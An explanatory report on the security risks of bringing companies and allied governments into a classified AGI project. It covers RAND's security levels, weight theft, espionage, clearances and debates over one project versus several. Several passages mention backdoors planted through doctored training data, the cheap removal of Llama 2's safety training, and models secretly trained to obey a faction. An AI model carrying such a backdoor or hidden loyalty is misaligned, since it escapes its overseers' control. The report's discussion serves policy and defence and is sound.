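# Security risks of including companies and allied governments in a classified advanced AI project

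## What a classified AI project would guard, and from whom

A classified AI project is a government programme to build very capable artificial intelligence in secret, with its results and methods legally restricted to people the government has cleared. Most writing on the subject assumes that the United States would run it, so most of the examples below are American. The lead government runs the project, sets its security rules and decides which companies and allied states may join as partners. It could hardly work alone, because the people who know how to train frontier models, the most capable AI models of their day, mostly work for private companies, and the chip supply chain crosses several allied countries. Each partner brings something the project needs, but also adds people, buildings and computer systems through which a secret can get out or a saboteur can get in. Security engineers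 call all of these openings together the attack surface.

### Where things stand in December 2026

As of December 2026, no government had publicly announced a single classified project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). Definitions of AGI vary; *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) uses the term for AI that matches or exceeds people in every cognitive area. A project could exist in secret, so the lack of an announcement doesn't show that none exists.

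In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race for AGI and acquire it, in a passage that Hastings-Woodhouse quotes. The Commission advises Congress and can only make recommendations.

The Genesis Mission, the American government's public AI programme, links AI, supercomputers and the Department of Energy's national laboratories to speed up scientific research. President Trump launched it by executive order in November 2025. Officials compare its urgency to that of the Manhattan Project, but its make-up is nearly the opposite of a closed programme's. According to the Chinese business site 虎嗅 (Huxiu), in *美国正式启动创世纪计划* (2026), the department picked its first 278 projects in July 2026 from more than 5,000 applications, in fields such as nuclear energy, new materials and quantum computing. Universities lead 168 of them. The 342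 participating institutions include 157 companies, and the federal commitment exceeds $5 billion. The mission aims to double the productivity of American science and engineering within ten years, and its aims do not include building a more general model.

The Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on 4 October 2026, coordinates federal policy. Its name is misleading because an executive order of 29 September had adopted "super intelligence" as the government's term for AI in general, as Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* explains. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the force, which reports to Trump and his chief of staff, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Its members have 120 days to deliver a report on AI risks, which would be due on 1 February 2027 if the count began with the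 announcement. Hindustan Times adds that one question in the charter is whether the law should require AI laboratories to tell the government about security breaches, which would be unnecessary if the government ran the laboratories.

The Justice Department set up its own task force in a memorandum dated 13 October 2026 and announced it on 5 November. According to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force*, it is meant to coordinate AI cases and protect American AI from misuse by foreign states, criminals and fraudsters. Its lawyers investigate and prosecute cases rather than build models.

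### Who would take part

Different partners would need very different amounts of access. A model developer such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind would bring researchers, training code and probably a finished model to start from, so its staff would know most of what a thief would want to learn about methods. A cloud host owns the data centre, and its engineers can work without understanding the training code, but they have physical access to the machines that store the model. A chip maker needs even less access, but the whole project depends on its chips, and its sales staff can guess the size of the planned model from the size of an order.

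Outside testers look for dangerous or unreliable behaviour by questioning the model, sometimes with its safeguards off, so they learn what it can do. An integrator builds the model into another system, perhaps one for intelligence analysts, and may have to run a copy at a site the developer does not control. One firm can do several of these jobs (Google trains models, designs AI chips and owns data centres), so the number of partners is a poor measure of how far the secrets have spread.

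Companies may not have much choice about joining. Hastings-Woodhouse points to the Defense Production Act, a US law that lets the president control the distribution of materials and compel firms to accept defence contracts. The government might make frontier training elsewhere nearly impossible by steering scarce computing power to its own project, without nationalising any company. She notes that lawyers disagree about how far the act would reach.

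An allied government's access would depend on its role in the project. An ally that only provides money needs to see very little, although its parliament will want to know what the money bought. An ally that hosts a data centre has a copy of the model on its territory, under its law and within reach of its intelligence services. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) mostly assumes a foreign thief who works by stealth, but it warns that a developer will find protection much harder in a country whose intelligence services have a history of using state power domestically. Other allies supply machines or materials. The Netherlands, for example, is home to ASML, whose equipment chip factories need to make the most advanced chips. Some allies could test models, as Britain's AI Security Institute already does, and some would only send questions to a model that stays in the lead country.

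### What there is to lose

Most of the attention goes to the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. They are the product of the computing power, data and know-how that went into training. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who copies the weights doesn't have to train the model, but he needs its architecture, or basic design, which he may be able to infer from the weights, and enough computing power to run it. RAND's researchers estimated in 2024 that this computing power cost under half a cent for roughly 750 words. The thief can also remove built-in safeguards. In his 2024 talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Jeffrey Ladish, who heads the research group Palisade, described how his colleagues removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 for a few hundred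 dollars.

Two features of model weights help the defender. A frontier model's weights take up terabytes, so a thief who copies them across a network has a fair chance of setting off an alarm. Few people need to read the whole file, because most work can go through an interface that returns only the model's answers. But a user can still copy some of the model's ability, more slowly, by collecting a great many answers and training another model on them, a practice called distillation. Any partner whose staff can question the model at length could do this.

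Algorithmic secrets, the unpublished methods for training better models with the same computing power, are harder to protect. RAND examined them in a second study, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026). These secrets include design choices made before training, techniques for improving a model afterwards and tricks for running it cheaply. Some amount to tens of thousands of lines of code, but others fit in a few sentences, and specialists at the study's workshop said a transformative idea could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

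The same study found that better methods halved the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. On that trend, a developer two years behind on methods would need about eight times as much computing power to match a rival, because two years is three halvings. Stealing all the missing methods would therefore help that developer as much as a data centre eight times the size. This probably overstates what a thief could gain today, since researchers published much of that progress and anyone can use it without stealing it.

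The value of what is stolen also depends on who steals it. A thief can use model weights at once, but a training method is worth little to someone without chips, data and engineers, unless he sells it to someone who has them. A state with those resources can apply the method to every model it trains afterward. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues conclude that certain insights are, in some respects, more strategically valuable than any single model.

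Companies scrape much of their training data from the public internet or buy it from firms that sell the same data to others, so RAND treats it as only partly under a developer's control. But a classified project might add intelligence reports or weapons-design records, and a leak of those would expose the sources behind them. The model could also repeat fragments of the records to anyone allowed to question it.

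The project would also want to hide its plans and what its models can do. A rival that learns the lead government is close to AGI might speed up its own work, steal or attack. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends that project leaders prepare for threats of military action as well as for stolen weights. This information leaks through test reports, hiring, chip orders and electricity contracts, and sometimes through the product itself. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Once outsiders could see that the approach worked, they could try to reproduce it.

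Finally, the project would guard the model's integrity, meaning that it behaves as its builders intended and nobody has tampered with it. An attacker can destroy this without stealing anything, such as by slipping doctored examples into the training data or planting a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes the model misbehave. Both RAND studies focus on theft and largely leave out tampering, so a project could meet their standards and still run a model that an enemy had altered.

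### Leakage, espionage and sabotage

Leakage is the loss of secrets through carelessness, disclosure or loose handling, with no spy involved. RAND counts at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irretrievably. In January 2024 the chief executive of Mistral, a French developer, confirmed that a model with performance near GPT-4's had leaked. He blamed an over-enthusiastic employee of a customer that held the model legitimately, through early access.

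Espionage is deliberate theft for a rival state or firm. Ladish gives the example of the American F-35 fighter. The government had spent more than $50 billion on its designs and other intellectual property, and many companies worked on the aircraft. Chinese hackers broke into some of the less secure companies, used that access to reach others, and stole many of the plans. Spies can also work from the inside, as Soviet agents did in the Manhattan Project.

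Sabotage is deliberate damage to the project, its equipment or the behaviour of its models. The best-known case in computing is Stuxnet, malicious software discovered in 2010. It changed the speed of centrifuges at an Iranian uranium-enrichment plant until they broke, while showing operators normal readings. The plant's control computers were not connected to the internet, and the attackers probably got in through contractors and portable drives.

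The distinction between theft and sabotage matters when a government chooses partners, because theft requires the ability to read something and sabotage requires the ability to change it. A firm that maintains cooling systems or supplies chips might never see a secret and still be well placed to do harm.

### How classified work lets outsiders in

Governments have admitted contractors and allies to secret work for most of a century, and the American rules are typical. A person needs a clearance, which is official permission granted after a background check. Applicants fill in a long form about their debts, relationships and foreign contacts, and investigators look for anything that would make them untrustworthy or easy to blackmail. With narrow exceptions, only citizens qualify, which is awkward for AI laboratories that recruit worldwide. The files are also a target. Ladish recounts how Chinese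 state hackers took 22 million records from the US government's personnel office, including clearance forms.

A clearance alone does not give its holder access to classified information. The holder must also need the particular information for his or her work, and the most sensitive programmes are kept in compartments, each with its own list of approved people. If there is a spy in one compartment, the damage should be limited to that compartment. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues make compartments the main principle for protecting algorithmic secrets, but they also describe the drawbacks. Useful techniques often have to reach many engineers before anyone can apply them, and at the highest levels of protection a developer would have to restrict its researchers' travel and communication and move them into isolated, shielded facilities. It is uncertain how much such rules would slow research,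 and much of the argument over including partners depends on the answer.

Companies need their own clearance, called a facility clearance. A government agency or an already cleared contractor must sponsor the company for work that requires classified material, and officials then vet its senior managers and its arrangements for storing that material.

Officials also look at who owns the firm. If a foreign investor could influence its decisions, the firm gets no clearance until it and the government agree on a remedy, which is stricter the more power the investor has. A minority shareholder may need only to accept the board's written limits. A foreign parent company may have to hand its voting rights to government-approved American citizens and keep little beyond the profits. Owners from close allies get somewhat easier terms. For some firms with Australian, British or Canadian parents, Congress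 has waived an extra approval that other foreign-owned firms need before they see the most sensitive categories of information.

Allied governments join by treaty or agreement. Each side promises to protect the other's secrets about as well as its own, and usually to accept the other's clearances. The central condition is that the receiving state may not pass a secret to anyone else, including a third country or even one of its own contractors, without the owner's consent. Intelligence services often call this the third-party rule. It depends on trust, since the owner cannot be sure what the receiver's officials do with a document.

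The rule is at least clear for documents. It is less clear for a model trained on the secrets of three states, because training blends its sources and nobody can remove one state's share from the weights. Each state could plausibly claim a veto over who uses the model. A joint project would do well to settle who holds a veto before training starts.

### RAND's five security levels

People who write about AI security use a scale from SL1 to SL5 to rate how strong an attacker a building or network could withstand. Being cleared is a legal status and does not measure this. Sella Nevo and colleagues introduced the scale in a 2024 RAND report, for which they interviewed 32 specialists from government, security firms and AI companies, listed 38 ways to steal model weights, and asked which kinds of attacker could use each one. Each level includes the security measures of the levels below it.

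| Level | Attackers the defences should stop | Some measures that start at this level |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Multifactor login, access logs, basic staff training |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights only on servers, guarded data centres, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Interfaces that make copying hard, an insider-threat programme, two independent layers of security |
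| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hacking groups and intelligence agencies | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave, vetting of investors, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A fully isolated network, supervised access for everyone, protection on a par with Top Secret compartments, eight independent layers |

A classified AGI project would presumably be a top-priority target for any rival that knew of it, so SL5, the highest security level, is the natural standard for it. Nevo and colleagues judged in 2024 that SL5 was out of reach and thought developers would probably need help from the national security community to achieve it. Ladish guessed that year that most laboratories were between SL2 and SL3. Even SL5 comes with a weaker assurance than the lower levels, since defences at the first four can "likely"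 stop the attackers they are meant for, whereas at SL5 one could "plausibly" claim to stop most of them.

SL3 is important for a project with partners because it is the first level that covers insiders. A defender at SL2 has made no particular provision for employees who abuse legitimate access, and every partner adds employees with such access. The 2024 list of attacks also includes bribery, extortion, placing an agent through the hiring process, and access that the organisation itself has approved.

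RAND has since extended the scale. In July 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues kept the 2024 levels for weights, renamed them WSL1 to WSL5, and added a parallel set, ISL1 to ISL5, for algorithmic secrets. They drew on 20 specialists and listed 44 ways for an attacker to obtain a method. A developer can aim for different levels on the two scales, such as WSL4 for its weights and ISL2 for its methods, if it thinks thieves are more likely to target the weights. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) is a first attempt to turn the top level into detailed requirements for AI data centres.

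The scale rests on expert judgement, and the experts agreed less about its higher levels. Some told RAND that the SL3 measures would be enough against anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the best-resourced states. These views are hard to check because most operations by such states never become public. The experts also disagreed about how many people should have authorised access to the weights. Some held that the weights could not be secure unless the number fell to the low tens, while others thought such a large cut unnecessary, impractical or unjustified.

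## The case for admitting as few outsiders as possible

Specialists told RAND that only a few tens of people should have access to a single developer's model weights. Other writers apply the same reasoning to the membership of a whole national project. They argue that if a rival state expected the United States to build AI far beyond human ability, it would assign its best spies and hackers to steal it, and today's AI companies could not keep them out. A thief needs only one copy of the weights, so the project is only as secure as its worst-defended member. On this view, the lead government should admit as few companies and allies as it can. The argument assumes that each new member makes theft more likely, which may not be true of a member that never holds anything worth stealing.

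### Aschenbrenner's national project

The idea of nationalising frontier AI research circulated inside AI companies before it reached Washington. Harris and Harris run Gladstone AI, an American firm that advises on AI and national security. In *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), they recall that a researcher took one of them aside during a laboratory tour and asked them to recommend nationalisation. They credit Leopold Aschenbrenner with bringing the idea into the mainstream security debate almost a year later.

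While at OpenAI, Aschenbrenner wrote an internal memo criticising the company's security. OpenAI fired him, allegedly for leaking sensitive information, and in June 2024 he published a long essay, *Situational Awareness*. He argued that superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than people at all tasks, could well arrive before 2030 if computing power kept growing and training methods kept improving. He expected alarming demonstrations or accidents to alert the security agencies. He thought the president would then consider ideas that seemed outrageous in 2024, such as locking down the laboratories, and a few hundred core researchers would move to a secure site.

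But he still wanted partners. He expected the leading laboratories to merge into the national effort more or less voluntarily, perhaps in a joint venture with the cloud companies and the government. He also wanted a tight alliance of democracies to develop superintelligence together, with Britain contributing Google DeepMind, and Japan and South Korea contributing their part of the chip supply chain. His model was the Quebec Agreement of 1943, in which Roosevelt and Churchill agreed to pool their countries' work on the atomic bomb. A wider group of countries, which could include non-democracies, would share the peaceful benefits in return for giving up their own superintelligence projects.

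His essay is therefore an awkward source for anyone arguing to exclude allies. A tight alliance would bring several more governments' officials and buildings into the project, and an attacker could target the weakest first.

### What Gladstone AI claims, and on what evidence

Harris and Harris make a fuller case for closure, based on twelve months of interviews with more than 100 people, including laboratory staff, former state hackers, intelligence professionals and special forces operators. They conclude that all the leading American laboratories are "almost certainly CCP-penetrated", meaning that the Chinese Communist Party has spies or hackers inside them. They think other powers have probably got in too, and they advise the government to assume that Beijing already knows every algorithmic secret the laboratories hold.

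On this account, the United States has no real lead to protect. Security professionals described how the race might end. Once an American laboratory got close to superintelligence, China would copy what it needed, quietly sabotage the laboratory's remaining work and finish first.

Most of the evidence is testimony from people Harris and Harris do not name. A former defence official with long counterintelligence experience judged that China had severely penetrated all the laboratories. Insiders said foreign states regularly stole the weights of leading models. A former OpenAI researcher described one security hole that could give users access to the company's most valuable weights and another that would have let any employee copy them out unnoticed. He said security staff and managers knew about both holes and left them open for months.

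Witnesses like these can show that a laboratory was easy to steal from, but they are less able to know whether anyone did, because a competent spy leaves few traces. The public cases that Harris and Harris cite are narrower than their conclusion, since none involved a known theft of frontier weights. Chinese hackers sent deceptive emails to OpenAI staff, a former Google engineer stole AI trade secrets for Chinese firms, and state-backed hackers obtained a Microsoft key that opened customers' cloud data. Chinese progress doesn't settle the matter either, because Harris and Harris consider China's laboratories serious contenders even without espionage.

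The testimony gives good reason to think that the laboratories were vulnerable in April 2025, but the claim that China was already inside nearly all of them is an informed judgement that outsiders can't check. Evidence of vulnerability may be enough to guide the choice of partners, because a government that plans to build something so valuable has to assume that someone will try to steal it.

Much of Harris and Harris's concern is about staff. A senior researcher at one laboratory told them that well over half of the researchers at such companies were born abroad and that many were Chinese nationals. Former intelligence officers described how China's security services put pressure on people through their families, first by limiting a relative's health care or career and eventually by imprisoning them. They said that some American citizens of Chinese descent face the same pressure. One person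 under this pressure could do a lot of damage. Researchers said that some single insights would let a rival train a frontier model ten times more efficiently, and that one expert could explain such an insight to another in ten minutes.

That is a good reason to ask candidates about relatives and property in China, but it does not show that any particular researcher has given in to pressure. The same companies also depend heavily on these researchers.

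### What Gladstone AI proposes

Harris and Harris would secure the laboratories before speeding up their research, because until then China would also gain from American progress. They want new data centres far from cities, since several teams have tentatively concluded that engineers can't bring an existing one up to the necessary standard. An expert who works with the laboratories estimated that reaching even SL4, the second-highest of RAND's security levels, would take at least 18 months to two years. If the work had begun when the report came out, it would have ended between October 2026 and April 2027 at the earliest.

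The new sites would need protection from sabotage as well as theft. A former special forces operator who visited a working data centre, built for about $2 billion, estimated that an attack costing under $20,000 could destroy a key component. The site's security chief said that repairs would take at least six months. If a rival destroyed the secure site, the project would have to stop or move its work somewhere less secure against theft.

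The Department of Energy would probably supervise the project, and staff would be vetted faster and more thoroughly than in the ordinary clearance process. Intelligence agencies would also disrupt rival AI programmes, because the security professionals Harris and Harris consulted did not believe defence alone could work. Harris and Harris admit that disruption could provoke retaliation but think a private race to superintelligence would provoke it too.

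One former intelligence official said that the only guaranteed defence against tampered equipment was to control every step of the supply chain, from mining the minerals to installing the parts. The United States could not do this soon, because some data-centre parts come only from China and Taiwan does most of the advanced packaging, the step that joins processors and memory into a working AI chip. A packaging plant planned for Arizona was due for completion in 2028, when its output would equal about a tenth of the capacity planned by TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most AI chips. Harris and Harris want to bring as much production home as possible, but they accept that perfect security is impossible and that the project would have to give up some security for speed.

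### What a centralised project would need inside

Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the government should take over AGI development. She asks what would make such a project less dangerous if it happened. She announces four priorities but names only three: keep checking how hard it is to control AI smarter than people, stay able to abandon the race, and plan from the start for what happens after AGI. Her seven safety features are:

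- rules and protected channels for reporting dangerous capabilities
- thresholds and procedures for pausing work
- a board with legal power to block risky steps
- internal auditors and a separate team that estimates risk
- a division that tracks rivals and plans for crises
- a project to develop ways of checking compliance with AI treaties
- limits on the use of AI to speed up AI research

Security and safety sometimes conflict in this design. Hastings-Woodhouse wants the training sites cut off from outside networks, so the president would have to order someone inside to stop a training run instead of using a remote switch. She also wants any member of the technical staff to be able to halt a run immediately. She acknowledges that a saboteur could abuse that power, so a pause of more than an hour would need approval from senior staff. If a state stole the weights, her crisis plans would include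 negotiating with it.

Her design also depends on outsiders. She expects the project to absorb many of the companies' employees, so independent experts for the board would have to come from elsewhere, such as METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. Board members would have the same access to data centres, information and staff as contractors on site. The treaty work could be done outside the core project, with lighter clearances, and foreign governments could join it. Each board member would be another person spies could target, but without them the project would have to oversee itself.

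### Closed to whom?

A closed project could mean one that excludes foreign partners, foreign staff or independent companies, and a government could exclude any of these without excluding the others.

Harris and Harris come closest to banning foreign partners. They write that superintelligence must be "built by, secured in, and controlled from America", which rules out sharing control with an ally. Allies could still have smaller roles. The United States would share the benefits with them and might work with the Dutch, Japanese and German governments to protect the makers of chip-making machines from spies and saboteurs. Aschenbrenner's tight alliance would give allies a much larger role. The disagreement has had practical consequences since 2026, when the United States limited its allies' access.

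None of these writers wants to ban foreign staff. Harris and Harris would expand an existing programme that lets American national laboratories hire people from abroad. But the citizenship rule for ordinary American clearances could still create a near-ban by default. *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025), an article in the online magazine AI Frontiers about what an AI Manhattan Project would involve, warns that the government might fail to clear a large fraction of the people it wanted. By one measure, nearly half of top-tier AI researchers come from China. That measure is based on where researchers took their first degree and is not a count of staff at American laboratories, so it is only a rough guide to how many people the project would lose.

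Some laboratory employees want to end the companies' independence, including the one who asked for nationalisation. A former executive at the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, also wanted to move the most sensitive research out of heavily penetrated companies. Harris and Harris instead recommend a partnership in which investors still earn returns and the government supervises security, because most of the specialists they consulted doubted that the government could run such a project from day to day, and because the cost would be enormous. The largest cloud companies expected to spend $300 billion on infrastructure in 2025, almost a fifth of the part of the federal budget that Congress sets each year.

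Even advocates of admitting as few outsiders as possible expect company researchers to build the model. They mainly want to take security decisions away from the companies.

### A small project can still leak

Excluding partners does not protect the project from spies among its own staff, and people are the part of any secure project most likely to leak, according to AI Frontiers. If Harris and Harris are right that China has already penetrated the laboratories, a government that recruited the laboratories' researchers would bring in some of the spies too. Harris and Harris want intensive vetting for this reason. The project's early security would therefore depend more on the quality of the vetting than on the number of partners.

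Strict isolation could also drive away the project's best people. Dean Ball, a policy researcher then at George Mason University, told AI Frontiers that top engineers would join a startup rather than move to rural North Dakota. Harris and Harris think many would accept the hardship because they see the work as a calling. Sella Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 study, said that the strictest rules, those of SL5, would apply only to small groups working directly on the frontier models. He also thinks a project needs SL5 only if it is important enough to face a serious danger of a top-priority attack by a state. Limiting the rules to small groups is harder for training methods, because many engineers have to know them.

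The project would also be hard to hide. Everyone Harris and Harris asked agreed that its electricity use would reveal it, and intelligence specialists warned that spreading it over several sites would expose the links between them. China would therefore know about the project from the start. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?*, a comparison of one project with several by the research group Forethought, raises the concern that a single project might provoke larger and earlier attacks. A single project would have fewer systems to defend, but not necessarily fewer security components in total. Its greater resources would help it protect itself, although the government could also help several separate projects do so.

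How much extra espionage a national project would attract depends on what rivals are already doing. If China already has its best people targeting the American laboratories, as Harris and Harris believe, a national project would attract little extra effort and could be much better defended. If China is holding back, announcing a project to build a decisive weapon could lead it to commit those people. The public evidence doesn't show which is true.

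The project would become more exposed once people started using the model. Nevo told AI Frontiers that there was no way to connect an AI system to the internet and be sure that attackers couldn't extract its weights. The government could keep the model on isolated networks, but Harris and Harris hope to repay private investors by selling access to models that are safe to release. A project that sold nothing would be easier to protect, but taxpayers would cover far more of the cost.

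## The case for relying on companies

Even Harris and Harris would have company researchers build the model, but other writers would leave much more to companies. These writers point out that companies already own most of what the project needs, and that several developers can watch one another in a way that one project's staff cannot. Their opponents doubt that the government could make several companies as secure as a single government project.

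### What the companies already hold

Companies own the best working models. In *The AI Grand Bargain*, a *Foreign Affairs* essay, Buchanan and Collins write that Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI lead in almost every assessment of general ability. They attribute this lead largely to the American practice of leaving development to the private sector. The Pentagon spent nearly $200 million in 2025 to bring commercial AI into military and intelligence work, according to *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal for stricter federal oversight.

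A government that trained its own model from scratch would have to catch up with companies whose models keep improving. According to Fist, Khan and colleagues in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, a set of proposals from the Institute for Progress, a think tank, AI capabilities double every seven months in software development and every five months in cybersecurity. If those rates held for two years while the government recruited staff and built data centres, the companies' models would improve about elevenfold in software and 28-fold in cybersecurity. A doubling on these measures doesn't make a model twice as useful, but a late start would clearly put the government at a serious disadvantage.

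Companies also own most of the computing power. The largest cloud companies expected to spend $300 billion on infrastructure in 2025. That is about ten times the government's recent investment in strategic industries of all kinds, which Observer's *Nvidia’s Governance Gaps* (2026) puts at $30.8 billion, in 49 deals since January 2025. The president might be able to commandeer chips under the Defense Production Act, but he would still need people who could use them.

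Almost everyone who understands the training code works for the companies. Mint's *AI companies play cat-and-mouse with secret-stealing spies* reports that the leading developers have added thousands of employees in a short time, many of them foreign nationals. Staff also move often between firms, which spreads both know-how and secrets. A government that recruited from only one company would probably miss useful methods at the others.

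The companies are also hiring security specialists. Anthropic hired 33 people for counterintelligence work in 2026 up to mid-November, compared with 14 in 2025 and nine in 2024, according to Ma's *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (2026), which also reports that the industry pays former spies $500,000. OpenAI has reportedly hired from the CIA, according to Constantin's *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (2026). This hiring shows that the companies take spying seriously, but not whether the new staff have stopped any. A government project would have to compete with the companies to hire people the government had trained.

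### Companies as cleared contractors

The government could own the project and hire companies to do the work under contract. The United States already runs its nuclear weapons laboratories this way, with companies and universities managing government-owned sites. For AI, an agency would clear each company and the employees needed for the project, and move the training to a site under the agency's rules. The companies could keep their other businesses.

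The main advantage of relying on companies is that the government could inspect their work as it happened. The Pentagon already stations Defense Contract Management Agency staff inside contractors' factories. AI developers, by contrast, oversee their own safety, a practice that *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* criticizes.

Government officials can leak too, so a government that relies on contractors would also need to limit access among its own staff. The Foundation for American Innovation's *America's Defenders Need an AI Fast Lane* warns that giving the whole government access would needlessly expose unreleased models to theft. It proposes restricting access to vetted teams in agencies that handle cyber defence, intelligence, the military and critical infrastructure, and sometimes to trusted private operators.

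Staffing is the biggest practical problem, because of the citizenship rule for clearances. Khawam and Schnabel (2026) argue in *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* that private American laboratories can keep recruiting the world's best researchers if they vet each person according to the risk they present. A classified project would need the government to apply the same idea to clearances, or to find work for foreign researchers outside the secret compartments.

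When the government takes companies as contractors, it gives up some of its freedom to change suppliers. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* describes a dispute that began when Anthropic tried to limit how the Defense Department could use its AI model Claude. According to Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth posted that his department had "kicked @AnthropicAI out of our building—forever". The department could threaten to drop Anthropic because other American companies sold competing models. If the government merged those companies' work into one project, it would have no other supplier when a contractor refused its terms, and the contractor's staff might be the only people who understood the code.

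The public might also lose some legal protection. Existing law can shield military suppliers from liability when their products fail, and *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* warns that it could shield AI companies even for risks they should have foreseen.

### Independent companies with government security

Alternatively, several companies could go on training their own models while the government set, funded or supplied their security. In *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Just Security, 30 November 2026), Feldman, Xiao and Dagher argue that Washington must treat the security of the leading laboratories as a national security responsibility and stop leaving it to private business judgement. Their position makes economic sense, because a company pays the full cost of extra security, but if China stole its model, much of the loss would fall on the rest of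 the country. Left alone, a company will therefore tend to spend too little.

The government could order companies to meet a high security standard, but it has not done so. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, under the executive order of 2 June 2026, officials develop a classified test of models' "advanced cyber capabilities", and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Companies may then choose to give the government early access. This system lets officials measure how dangerous a model is as a hacking tool, but it doesn't require the company to guard the model any better.

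The order also expressly disclaims any power to require a licence, but the system may be less voluntary in practice. In October, Conner (2026) called it a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*. The administration had still not published the framework at that point, and outsiders could not tell which models it covered.

A government that provides money can attach security conditions to it, but recent American deals have attached few. Observer reports that the government's 9.9 per cent stake in the chip maker Intel came with no board seat and no right to information, and that officials agreed to vote with the board. It argues that no office in Washington can follow every customer, supplier and shipment, so oversight has to come from a national security officer inside the company.

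Observer's main example is Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips. In May 2026 the company disclosed that it had no chief compliance officer. That autumn its board said a new one would report to the directors, but within a week it put the post under the chief executive, Jensen Huang. Huang had resigned on 12 November, during a scandal over whether Chinese intelligence had targeted him. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the board reinstated him 11 days later, after President Trump lobbied it directly. A compliance officer who reports to the person under scrutiny offers little protection. The government had influence over Nvidia, but Trump used it informally, to decide who ran the company rather than to set security rules.

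The government could also give companies intelligence that they can't buy. *Beyond Corporate Promises*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends that officials share intelligence and security expertise with developers and help them agree on good practice. Companies can hire former intelligence officers, but they still depend on the government for current intelligence, such as which of their employees a foreign service is approaching.

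Some protection can come from ordinary law. Dagher (2026) writes in *America Must Protect Its Training Data* that American firms are selling training data to Chinese laboratories, and that officials could stop these sales with existing powers. Stopping them would protect data held by the many suppliers that a classified project's security would not cover.

The government would give up a good deal of control under this arrangement. The companies would choose their own staff, decide how fast to work and keep the right to refuse a customer. They would also lobby over the rules. In May, Trump was due to sign an earlier version of the June order that included a 90-day review period before release. He cancelled after Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the investor David Sacks called to argue that it would slow American laboratories in their competition with China, according to *Trump's AI push turns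 government into reviewer, warfighter supplier and possible shareholder* (Buntz, 2026). The version he signed has a review of up to 30 days.

Strict rules could also concentrate the industry, which supporters of independent companies want to avoid. Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, objects that mandatory audits and similar requirements are fixed costs that large laboratories can absorb but small ones can't. Guarded data centres are the same kind of cost, so if the government demanded very high security from every developer, only a few rich companies might be able to comply.

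### One project or several

In a Forethought note published in December 2024 and updated in March 2025, Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson compared having a single Western AGI project with having several. They looked at how the choice would affect racing, the concentration of power and information security. They describe their work as rough and say repeatedly that they could be wrong.

A single project would remove most of the racing between Western companies, though teams inside it might still compete. It would also remove some useful competition, since rivals have reasons to criticise each other's systems and publish safety research. The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. Pooling Western computing power could lengthen the American lead, and a country with a long lead can slow down at a dangerous moment without falling behind. But China might centralise its own AI development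 in response or try to slow the United States, for instance by blockading Taiwan. A government that had justified its project as a race against China might find it politically difficult to pause, even with a long lead.

Hadshar and Davidson worry most about how a single project would affect who holds power. The public would have worse access to advanced AI, because the project wouldn't need to sell its best models to keep up with competitors. Someone could also secretly train its models to obey a particular person or faction, which could help them stage a coup, and few people outside the project would have the skill to discover this. The project could have a board, limits on its powers, and companies that adapt and sell its models. Hadshar and Davidson think these safeguards would be a weaker check than real rivals, because the project could abandon them once it was powerful enough.

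They are less sure about security, but they expect centralising to protect the weights better against weaker thieves than against China, which has the resources and the strongest motive to steal them.

Their best guess is that centralising is "probably net bad", mainly because it would concentrate power. This depends partly on their belief that the government could and would protect several projects well enough. They see no reason in principle why it couldn't, but note that they are not security experts. They also put the risk of catastrophe from AI with the wrong goals below 10 per cent, lower than many others do. Someone who put it much higher might accept more concentration of power to reduce it.

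One reply in the note's comments is that security for several projects will not match security for one. The government can share some help with almost no extra effort, because once specialists have written a standard or identified a hacking method, every company can use their work. But an experienced counterintelligence officer who works at one company is not available to another, and if existing data centres are as hard to secure as Harris and Harris found, three independent companies might need three new sites. The reply is therefore strongest if the project needs SL5, where the main shortage is of people and buildings. At lower levels, where security depends more on shared standards, several companies could come closer to the security of one.

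In his August 2026 essay *Locked Down*, Leicht accepts that the US government will take tighter control of frontier AI and that the security risks are real. He asks for protective measures that spread some power as well as concentrating it, because he fears that the technology will otherwise end up with intelligence agencies or unaccountable political appointees.

### Foreign shareholders under the host state's law

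The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposes a more open arrangement, which he calls open global investment. One or more companies would develop AGI, people and governments around the world could buy shares, and each company's home state would regulate it. That state could still block a dangerous product, halt development until the company met safety and security standards, and require vetting of technical staff. Bostrom thinks the American AI industry already roughly fits this description.

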